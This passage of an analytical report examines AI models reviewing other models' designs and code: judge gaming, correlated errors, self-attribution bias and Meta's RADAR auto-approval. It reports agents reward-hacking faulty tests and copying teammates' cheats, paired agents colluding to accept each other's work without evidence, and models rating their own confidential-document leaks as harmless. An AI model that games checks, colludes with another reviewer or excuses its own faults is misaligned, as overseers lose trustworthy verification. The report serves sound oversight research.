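Review becomes weaker if a rejected design can be resubmitted. Suppose a flawed design has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all ten of its first ten attempts is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once. In general, if the chance of passing on each attempt is q, the chance of passing within n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To keep the overall chance at 10% over ten attempts, the reviewer could pass a flawed design only about 1% of the time on each attempt.

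Real attempts aren't independent. The designer model may fix the flaw, which is the purpose of the loop, and a reviewer that reliably recognises the flaw will reject it every time. But the designer model can also use each rejection to work out what the reviewer objects to. It can then change whatever prompted the objection and leave the flaw in place, which would make later attempts more likely to pass than the first.

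Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a system selects the work that a model judge rates highest. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems, then judged them without seeing the tests that determined whether they worked. When the system submitted one random solution per problem, the judge approved about 47% of them, and 27% passed the tests. When it submitted the solution the judge rated highest, the judge approved about 88%, but only 29% passed.

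Training against the judge has a similar effect. Zhou trained a slightly larger model on school mathematics problems and rewarded answers that the model itself judged correct. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after the training, up from 44% before.

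A judge's approval rate can exceed the designer model's accuracy by more when the model is right less often. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The approval rate is then a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, which exceeds accuracy by (1 − a)f − am. This gap is at most 1 − a, so the approval rate can be up to 10 percentage points too high if the designer model is right 90% of the time, and up to 80 points too high if it is right 20% of the time.

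Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning step by step. When the models could reason this way, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest when a design task is near the limit of what the designer model can do, which is also when people most want to rely on a reviewer.

When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given, the share of wrong mathematics answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. Telling it to recompute the answer, without making it commit to one first, had left the share at 72%. *Adversarial Review* similarly prompts each reviewer to work out what a correct solution would do before reading the code.

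Having the judge answer first depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the programming test, it made the smallest judge slightly worse. It made a larger judge harder to fool, but that judge still approved many faulty programs. The method is also harder to apply to a software architecture or an ethics requirement, because neither has a single correct answer to compare with. A reviewer could still list the threats it expects before reading how the design deals with them.

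A system can exploit a judge's preferences even without training the designer model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that automatically rewrote a model's prompt to improve its scores. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it made the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations. The judge also agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set used to adjust it, but on only 52% of the full set.

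*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that generate several answers and keep the one that an imperfect judge scores highest. As the number of answers grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. The paper also proves that this pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of such methods. The eventual decline is a reason to limit the number of attempts even when more would require no extra resources.

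The reviewer can also adapt to the designer model. *PROVE* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues in which two AI agents had to check each other's work. A communication limit stopped them from sending the log they needed as evidence. In 93.6% of the runs across ten models, they began to accept each other's work without the log, because both earned a reward when they did. Giving the agents less of their shared history reduced the problem.

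A panel can use a new reviewer in each round and still follow the rule that it should remember earlier decisions. The new reviewer could receive a list of security controls and the reasons for them, without the record of who approved whose work.

### When other agents see rejected work

Even if a reviewer correctly rejects a bad design, that may not contain the problem if other agents can still read the design. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents working on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to cheat the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

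In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

In most experiments, a program assigned the labels by running the tests. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", still cheated. They may have done so because the rejected code showed them a method that passed the faulty test, while every honest solution in the record had failed it.

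The acceptance label still affected how often agents cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before acceptance. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it labelled the cheat as accepted.

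Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every problem had a faulty test that code couldn't pass without cheating. Agents with a fair test would have less reason to copy a cheat, so the percentages probably overstate how often agents would do so in ordinary development.

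The result suggests that designer models shouldn't share rejected drafts as freely as accepted ones. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected code from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested whether this stops the cheating from spreading. The designer model would also need an explanation of why its draft failed, and a detailed explanation could teach the next agent the same trick.

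## Errors that reviewers share with designers and with each other

Two AI reviewers can miss the same flaw without seeing each other's reports. They may have learned the same mistaken rule, or the flaw may be hard to spot. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on how often it catches flaws the first one missed.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a flaw with probability m, and their misses have a correlation of r. The probability that both miss it is

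**m² + r·m(1 − m)**

If the misses are independent, r is 0 and only m² remains. The other term is the covariance, since m(1 − m) is the variance of each reviewer's misses. In the table, each reviewer misses 40% of flaws, like the reviewer in the earlier examples.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
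| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

A second reviewer adds less the more its errors overlap with the first reviewer's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches 30% of the flaws the first one missed. A reviewer with independent errors would add as much by catching only 30% of all flaws, though a weaker reviewer might also raise more false alarms.

A designer model avoids many of the flaws it can recognise, so the flaws left in its finished designs are mostly ones it can't recognise. A reviewer with the same misconceptions may catch 60% of flaws in a general test but a much smaller share of the flaws in those designs.

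Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% of flaws overall, but both miss the same 25%, a correlation of about 0.38.

People also make the same errors as each other. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program so that the other versions can outvote one team's mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which such programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. A few kinds of fault, many of them in particular geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures. Later research found that ambiguities and omissions in the specification were another important cause, but that having several versions can still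 make a system more reliable.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and whose questions usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

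The random baseline may make the models look more alike than they are, since a tempting wrong option could attract people too. The 60% can't serve as r in the formula because it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. Shared errors matter more when one model judges another's work, since the judge will mark any mistake it shares as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

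*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure closer to r. It builds on an existing score that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, then corrects for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the score is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals r.

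Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even though the comparison paired only models from different developers.

Nine models also judged other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

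In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

This probably exaggerates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be off by the same amount in the same direction on every question, even though all they shared was a lack of knowledge. The human figures come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable.

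None of these three studies tested design review, and most of the models are now old. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is the most worrying for current reviewers, but it needs checking on tasks that require a model to look for flaws.

### Tests on code and documents

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the work.

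Two reviews by Claude in separate new conversations together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. The two Claude reviews also overlapped more, with about 52% of their combined findings appearing in both, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

If that 52% applies to the pairs that found 42.7% of the errors, each Claude review in a pair found about a third of the errors, and the correlation between the two reviews' misses was about 0.5. Two independent reviews of the same quality would together have found about 54%.

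However, the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the pair's variety, since the pair did not find significantly more problems than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Using a different model was also not enough to improve the review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored lower than Claude did when Claude reviewed the work in the same conversation that had produced it.

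The Claude results are less certain than the others because Song has no raw output for them. The errors were planted, so Claude would not necessarily make them itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether reviewers are independent of each other than about whether they are independent of the designer.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) used much smaller tests to look for shared blind spots. Claude reliably found textbook programming bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Zietsman then tried five short functions that each broke a rule from a specialised field. Four AI tools each reviewed every function five times without being told the rule. The table shows how many of each tool's five reviews found the bug.

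| Rule the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the "gas day" in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in medical records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function gave jets 45 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 30, when the rule is the other way round. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct. Asking Claude again would only have made the wrong values look better confirmed. Only Gemini raised a useful objection, and a majority vote among the four tools would have approved the code.

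Using a different model as the reviewer did not help catch an error involving diagnosis codes. Codes that describe the external cause of an injury can't be a patient's main diagnosis, but none of the 20 reviews noticed that the code under review broke this rule. A company's unpublished policies pose the same problem for every model, because no model could have learned them in training.

Zietsman concludes that a reviewer needs a specification written independently of the code, preferably as tests that a computer can run. Without one, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. Such tests caught every planted bug, but this was nearly guaranteed because Zietsman knew what the bugs were when writing them. An accident in an earlier experiment is more informative. Comments in the code had stated the rules, and Claude was comparing the code with them. After Zietsman removed the rules,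 Claude missed one of the five bugs in every review and raised a different concern instead.

These tests are tiny and their bugs were chosen to be obscure, so the percentages mean little. But the conclusion fits Anthropic's larger test, in which Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many logic bugs when it received the rules those bugs broke.

### Why three models can report different flaws

A comparison published in November 2026 seems to contradict the evidence of shared errors. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects for security flaws, with the same instructions and the same checks on their findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, 100 of the 121 distinct issues (83%) were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

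The two kinds of result are compatible because they come from different tasks. In a multiple-choice test, every model has to answer every question, so its errors reflect its judgments about those questions. In an open search through a large program, a model can also miss a flaw because it never examined the right code or examined it only briefly. Two models that would give the same answer about a particular line may therefore miss different flaws because they concentrate on different parts of the program.

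Such a search can produce little overlap. Suppose, for example, that the projects contain 286 issues and each model independently finds a random sixth of them.

| Models that report the issue | Echo's comparison | Three independent random searches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 99 |
| Two | 20 | 20 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| None | Unknown | 166 |

The match doesn't prove that the models searched this way. They didn't all find the same number of issues, and some of the 121 may be false alarms, which different models are less likely to share. But it shows that overlap can be small even if the models don't have complementary talents. A small overlap can also be a sign that the models together have missed many issues.

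The number of false alarms is quite uncertain. The models initially reported 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a cleanup that removed duplicates, false positives, and findings about documented behaviour or code that an attacker couldn't reach. Echo then tried to demonstrate 55 of the findings that the models had rated high or critical, and succeeded with 42. It did not test the findings rated medium or low, and the projects' maintainers had not confirmed the results.

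Each model also ran only once, so the comparison can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Song's two Claude reviews had only about half of their findings in common, so a second run of Mythos might also have found many new issues.

The models sometimes disagreed about the same code. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw as critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behaviour, not a bug. Echo's automated check rated it low. In Airbnb's test, Sonnet reliably found a mistake that GPT-5.5 had read and ignored, which also suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation.

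Tests on two old bugs found by Mythos illustrate how much it matters whether a model has to search for the relevant code. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that when the security company AISLE gave eight models only the relevant code from the FreeBSD operating system, all eight caught the flaw. Results varied more on a harder bug in OpenBSD, another operating system, but one of the models worked out how to exploit it and suggested essentially the right fix. In a test described in Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, five other models received the whole OpenBSD file and were asked to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus named the right function every time, but only once as its main finding.

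Better instructions can widen a search for vulnerabilities as much as adding another model can. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl compared four models on a financial application and a voting application. Together the models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two of these were reported by all four. This small overlap overstates the differences between the models, since one reviewed only the financial application and the models received different prompts. When Nohl split the instructions for the financial application into several focused prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43 findings instead of 22. The findings are unverified, so some of the increase may be false alarms.

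A company that wants to find more flaws could therefore use several models, run the same model more than once, or assign each reviewer a different part of the code. Rerunning the same model is much less useful for getting an independent opinion on one decision, such as whether a fuel rule is right. The reviewers all answer the same question, so any misconceptions they share can lead them to the same wrong answer.

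### When a model judges its own work

A model can also be too lenient because of where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping an action the same, such as changing code or forwarding an email, and varying only how they presented it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

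In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as material supplied by the user. In another version, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third version, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. A patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a working patch was rated higher than a faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

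| Where the model's own patch appeared | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| New conversation, supplied by the user | 0.99 |
| The model's previous reply | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a faulty patch above a working one in about one pair in 100, compared with about one pair in nine when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings in the same reply rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so a stricter passing score would not fully solve the problem.

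The effect could be much larger where security was at stake. The researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices, such as running commands insecurely, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

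Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In the new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, another model or nobody. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Deleting "you wrote this" from a review prompt therefore doesn't fix the bias if the patch is still in the model's previous reply.

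The bias was usually much weaker for work that another model or a person had written. In the coding test, discrimination on another model's patches was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as the reviewer's own. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of old patches could therefore measure 0.99, then get 0.89 when the model reviews its own code.

This may also explain why Song found little benefit from a fresh conversation. On a score that combines precision and recall, Claude got 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. Song had planted errors in that work, so some of the mistakes Claude was judging were not its own. Song also asked for a list of errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating.

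The exact size of the bias in real projects is unknown. The tasks were short and simple, and a discrimination of 0.99 is far better than AI reviewers achieve on hard security flaws. The models tested also predate the current ones. Still, copying the design and its requirements into a new conversation for review is an easy precaution. This loses some of the savings from reusing the designer model's conversation, but a wrongly approved patch could cost much more.

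Starting the reviewer in a fresh conversation doesn't remove mistaken beliefs that the designer and reviewer both learned in training, so it only partly addresses the risk in OpenAI's use of one model for both jobs. A team also needs to test the reviewer on designs from the model it will review, presented as they are in the team's own system. Otherwise the test can miss both the shared beliefs and the effect of the conversation on the review.

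### Preference for AI-written work

A reviewer might also prefer a style that resembles its own. This preference could affect the verdict even in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the author. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a reviewer rates the same text higher because of where it appears in the conversation.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, first tested whether models can recognise their own code. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, saw short Python programs and had to say whether they had written each one. Their accuracy, with their own programs and other models' programs weighted equally, ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never said a program was its own.

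When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, most tended to choose the longer and better documented one. Models that write long programs therefore seemed good at recognising their own work, while DeepSeek-V3, which writes short ones, did worse than chance.

Claude Haiku preferred its own work in one comparison. It judged its own program better than DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's program in 63% and 64% of the same pairs. The researchers then removed comments and type labels, gave the variables neutral names and standardised the formatting. Claude's preference disappeared, although the programs worked as before.

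These results are hard to reconcile with one of Khullar and colleagues' explanations for their findings, that models in some way recognise work they have just produced. Familiar patterns may affect a model's ratings even if the model can't identify them when asked. Even after the cleanup, the code still contained such patterns, and a simple program trained to spot them could pick GPT-5's code out of a pair at least 93% of the time. The two studies also used different tasks, and Barkhordar and Thapa tested mostly small models on programs of about 7 to 20 lines, so larger models or longer designs might give different results.

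Removing comments before a review may also remove explanations of what the code is supposed to do. A team could put that information in a separate specification and give it to the reviewer with the comment-free code. This would also make it harder for a designer model to win approval for a faulty program by adding impressive documentation.

Models that review written work also favor writing by other models. In Li, Gu and colleagues' *LLM-REVal* (2025), a system based on DeepSeek models wrote research papers on the same topics as 100 papers that people had submitted to a machine learning conference. Reviewers based on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. In direct comparisons, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, so switching to another company's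 model would not have solved the problem.

AI reviewers scored the AI-written papers higher than the human ones, even though the system that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of the AI-written paper, they preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%. Because of how the pairs were chosen, they probably make the AI reviewers look worse than a random sample would.

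To separate writing style from content more directly, Li and colleagues had a model rephrase parts of the human papers while keeping the content the same. After it rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10, close to the passing score of 6. Small changes in wording could therefore decide whether a borderline paper passed.

An AI reviewer can give useful advice even if its scores favour the wrong papers. People checked 174 problems that AI reviews had identified and that rewriting could address, and found improvements in 81 of them after revision.

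The AI reviewers also tended to give lower scores to human-written papers on subjects such as bias, risk and the limitations of a method when the papers' summaries used more negative words. AI-written papers on these subjects had a more positive tone and did not lose points. The study used finished papers, not research protocols, but an ethics reviewer with the same tendency could penalise researchers who describe their risks frankly and reward those who make the same risks sound harmless.

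## Who approves the design, and how people use the verdict

The harm an AI reviewer's mistakes can do depends on what its verdict decides. The reviewer may be able only to comment on a design, or also to block it. Meta lets an AI reviewer approve low-risk code changes without a person, and software engineers have begun to discuss "lights-off" factories, where AI could approve anything.

### Levels of authority

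The AI reviewer in the earlier example catches 30 of the 50 flawed designs among 1,000 and wrongly flags 95 sound ones. Suppose that people catch half of the flawed designs they read, that people and the AI miss flaws independently, and that someone fixes every flaw either reports. Suppose also that half of the 1,000 designs count as low-risk, and that these include only five of the 50 flawed ones.

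| What the AI reviewer can do | Flawed designs released | Designs a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI reviewer) | 25 | 1,000 |
| Comment | 10 | 1,000 |
| Comment and block | 10 | 1,000 |
| Approve low-risk designs | 11 | About 550 |
| Approve any design | 20 | 0 |

If the reviewer can only comment, people still read the 20 flawed designs it missed and catch ten of them. Letting the reviewer block designs wouldn't catch any more of these, because it can't block a design over a flaw it hasn't noticed. It would stop authors from ignoring a correct finding, as they may when the reviewer only comments. But each of the 95 false alarms would then hold up a sound design until someone overrides the reviewer or changes something harmless to satisfy it.

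Letting the reviewer approve low-risk designs releases one more flawed design than having it only comment, and saves people almost half of their reading. This is worthwhile only if the low-risk label is accurate. If the low-risk half contained 25 of the flawed designs instead of five, 15 would be released.

The table's figures also hold only if people read as carefully as before. If they stop reading designs that the AI has passed, all 20 of the flaws it missed get through, whether the AI can approve any design or only comment.

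Some systems deliberately let AI reviewers comment but not approve. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for writing scientific papers in which the paper's owner must approve the work at eight points, from the scope of the study to the final release. AI reviewers can point out gaps and inconsistencies, but they can't decide that the evidence is sufficient, because a weak claim might pass just by sounding persuasive to another model. In a test, two commercial models invented up to 25% of their citations without the system's rules and none with them. The rules about evidence produced that improvement, so the test doesn't show how many errors the owner's approvals would catch.

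*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that an AI model review every change and that one designated person then decide which changes need a human reviewer. This saves time, but that person has to be willing to doubt the model when it reports no problems. Only 13% of the language-model security systems in Nie and colleagues' survey include any human review.

### What people do with AI findings

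*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) tested how AI advice affects people who check a list of threats. In the study, 41 master's students received descriptions of two common software tasks, one involving GitHub and the other Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Each description came with five real threats and five false ones, and the students had to pick out the real ones. Some could consult GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither.

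The first two columns of figures show the group averages, and the last one follows from them.

| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| AI advice and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with AI advice accepted more valid threats but also more invalid ones, so they made about as many correct decisions as students without any help. Those with both the advice and the diagram did little better than chance. All 21 students who could consult the model took its first answer.

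Those 21 also knew less about security than the others, which may explain some of the difference. The groups had only about ten students each, and the model is very old. Mbaka and Tuma ran this pilot to prepare for a study with professionals, who might question the advice more. The experiment tested whether people believe an AI model that supports a finding, but for approval it matters more whether they believe one that reports no problems.

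Experts may gain less from AI reviews than expected. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked in the code. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time or feel more confident. The paper also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company. Developers there acted on many of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

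A comment about a small problem can distract a reader from a serious one elsewhere. Developers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) worried that false alarms would do the same. One of them also saw a large potential benefit, because an AI model could probably spot a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of two operations), which a person would almost never catch while reading.

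Teams can also rely too heavily on an AI reviewer when it finds nothing, so Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn them not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Everyday experience won't necessarily correct this mistake. More than 80% of users' reactions to the OpenAI reviewer's comments are positive, but users can react only to the comments they see. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on known defects. Comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, were useful 78% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects. A team that used it every day would see mostly good advice, not the missed defects, and might come to trust it.

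A company could measure overreliance on the AI reviewer by occasionally reintroducing an old flaw that the reviewer is known to miss, using a test copy of a change. If people catch such flaws less often after seeing a clean AI verdict than without one, they are relying on the verdict too much.

There is even less evidence about ethics review. In the *Privy* study described earlier, AI suggestions helped people write better privacy assessments, but the study didn't test what people do when a model reports no ethical problems with a design.

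### Meta's RADAR

Meta has gone further than most companies by letting software approve and merge many changes that nobody has read. It built the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in response to a rapid increase in code. In one year, the amount of code in a typical change more than doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

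RADAR first checks where a change came from, because the conditions depend on the source. A "runbook" in the table is a prewritten set of instructions for an AI agent making one kind of change, such as removing unused code.

| Source of the change | What the source must satisfy | Risk score needed | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rule | People have approved the program | None | No |
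| Program that uses a language model | People have vetted its configuration | Usually among the safest 20% | Yes |
| AI agent with a runbook | No production incidents in 60 days, few reversals or rejections, and a daily limit | Safest 50% for runbooks on an approved list, 20% for others | Yes |
| Human programmer | A suitable job and a place on a rota for dealing with failures | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

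The risk score comes from a separate machine learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident (a failure in the live service). Each part of Meta can set its own thresholds. One part has in effect switched off the score for changes made by bots and relies directly on the AI reviewer, so the reviewer has much more authority there than elsewhere.

Whatever the score, RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, code covered by a US law on financial reporting, or code that needs additional reviews under other rules. A programmer's change is also ineligible if someone has already rejected it, it touches certain files, or it contains certain phrases. Meta permanently bans runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

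Next, a language model reads the change and sorts each part into predefined categories. Safe categories include removing dead code, adding tests, editing comments and reorganising code without altering what it does. Signs of risk include logic errors, large structural changes, slower performance and security flaws such as exposed passwords. The model can accept the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person.

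Adams and colleagues don't report how often a change with a confidence of 8 turns out to be safe, so the threshold is hard to interpret. But the change also has to pass deterministic checks, such as automatic builds and tests, whose results don't depend on the model's confidence.

A bot's change then merges after a delay in which a person can still reject it. For a programmer's change, RADAR first decides whether it can merge immediately and be reviewed by a human later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether the change needs human review at all. The programmer can always ask for a human review.

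RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it now handles up to 25,000 a day. People later reversed its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and its rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of theirs.

### Selection and the incident rate

RADAR takes the changes that were already least likely to cause an incident, so the low incident rate doesn't show that AI reviews code better than people.

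Meta's description of its risk score shows how strong this effect can be. In its example, a score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes caused 100 incidents, 60 would come from the 1,000 flagged changes (6%) and 40 from the other 9,000 (0.4%). The unflagged changes would therefore have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones, even if the same people reviewed both groups equally well. RADAR also filters by the kind of change, its source and that source's record, so selection could easily account for the whole fiftyfold difference.

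Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. A fair comparison would take changes that all qualify for RADAR, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the incidents in the two halves. Incidents among such changes may be so rare that the comparison would need a very large sample, but Meta merges enough of these changes to try it.

The incident rate also covers all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR did not merge itself. People may have reviewed many of those, or their authors may have abandoned them. In the worst case, where every incident came from a change that RADAR merged, the rate among merged changes would still be very low, at about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents, and it seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would not have caught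 any of them. But they made that judgement afterwards, and it doesn't replace a comparison.

Other results in the paper are harder to use. Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR then approved 60% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate. They also say RADAR cut the median time to close a change by over 330%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

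The record is good evidence that a company with extensive tests, gradual releases and quick ways to undo mistakes can let software approve hundreds of thousands of routine changes without many serious failures. A company that copied the AI reviewer without those protections couldn't expect the same result. The figures also can't measure losses that build up slowly, and Adams and colleagues warn that the balance between speed and shared knowledge may shift as RADAR takes on more work.

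### Letting AI approve anything

In a fully automated software factory, an AI reviewer would also have to judge the large and unusual changes that RADAR leaves to people. To test this, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each contained a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewer could explore the project but wasn't told about the bug. It counted as successful if the bug was among its five most important findings.

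On the open-source projects, the best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. The average combines two kinds of bug, which have different implications for whether AI should replace people:

| Bugs in open-source projects | Found by the Opus 5 reviewer |
|---|---|
| Bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people discovered after the merge | 64.2% |

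If this reviewer replaced people, it would miss about a fifth of the bugs they caught but catch almost two thirds of the bugs they missed. At these rates, if people missed as many bugs as they caught, AI review alone would find more bugs than human review alone, and using both would find the most. The benchmark can't show whether AI or human review would find more bugs in practice, because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bug. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered and doesn't penalize false alarms among the five findings.

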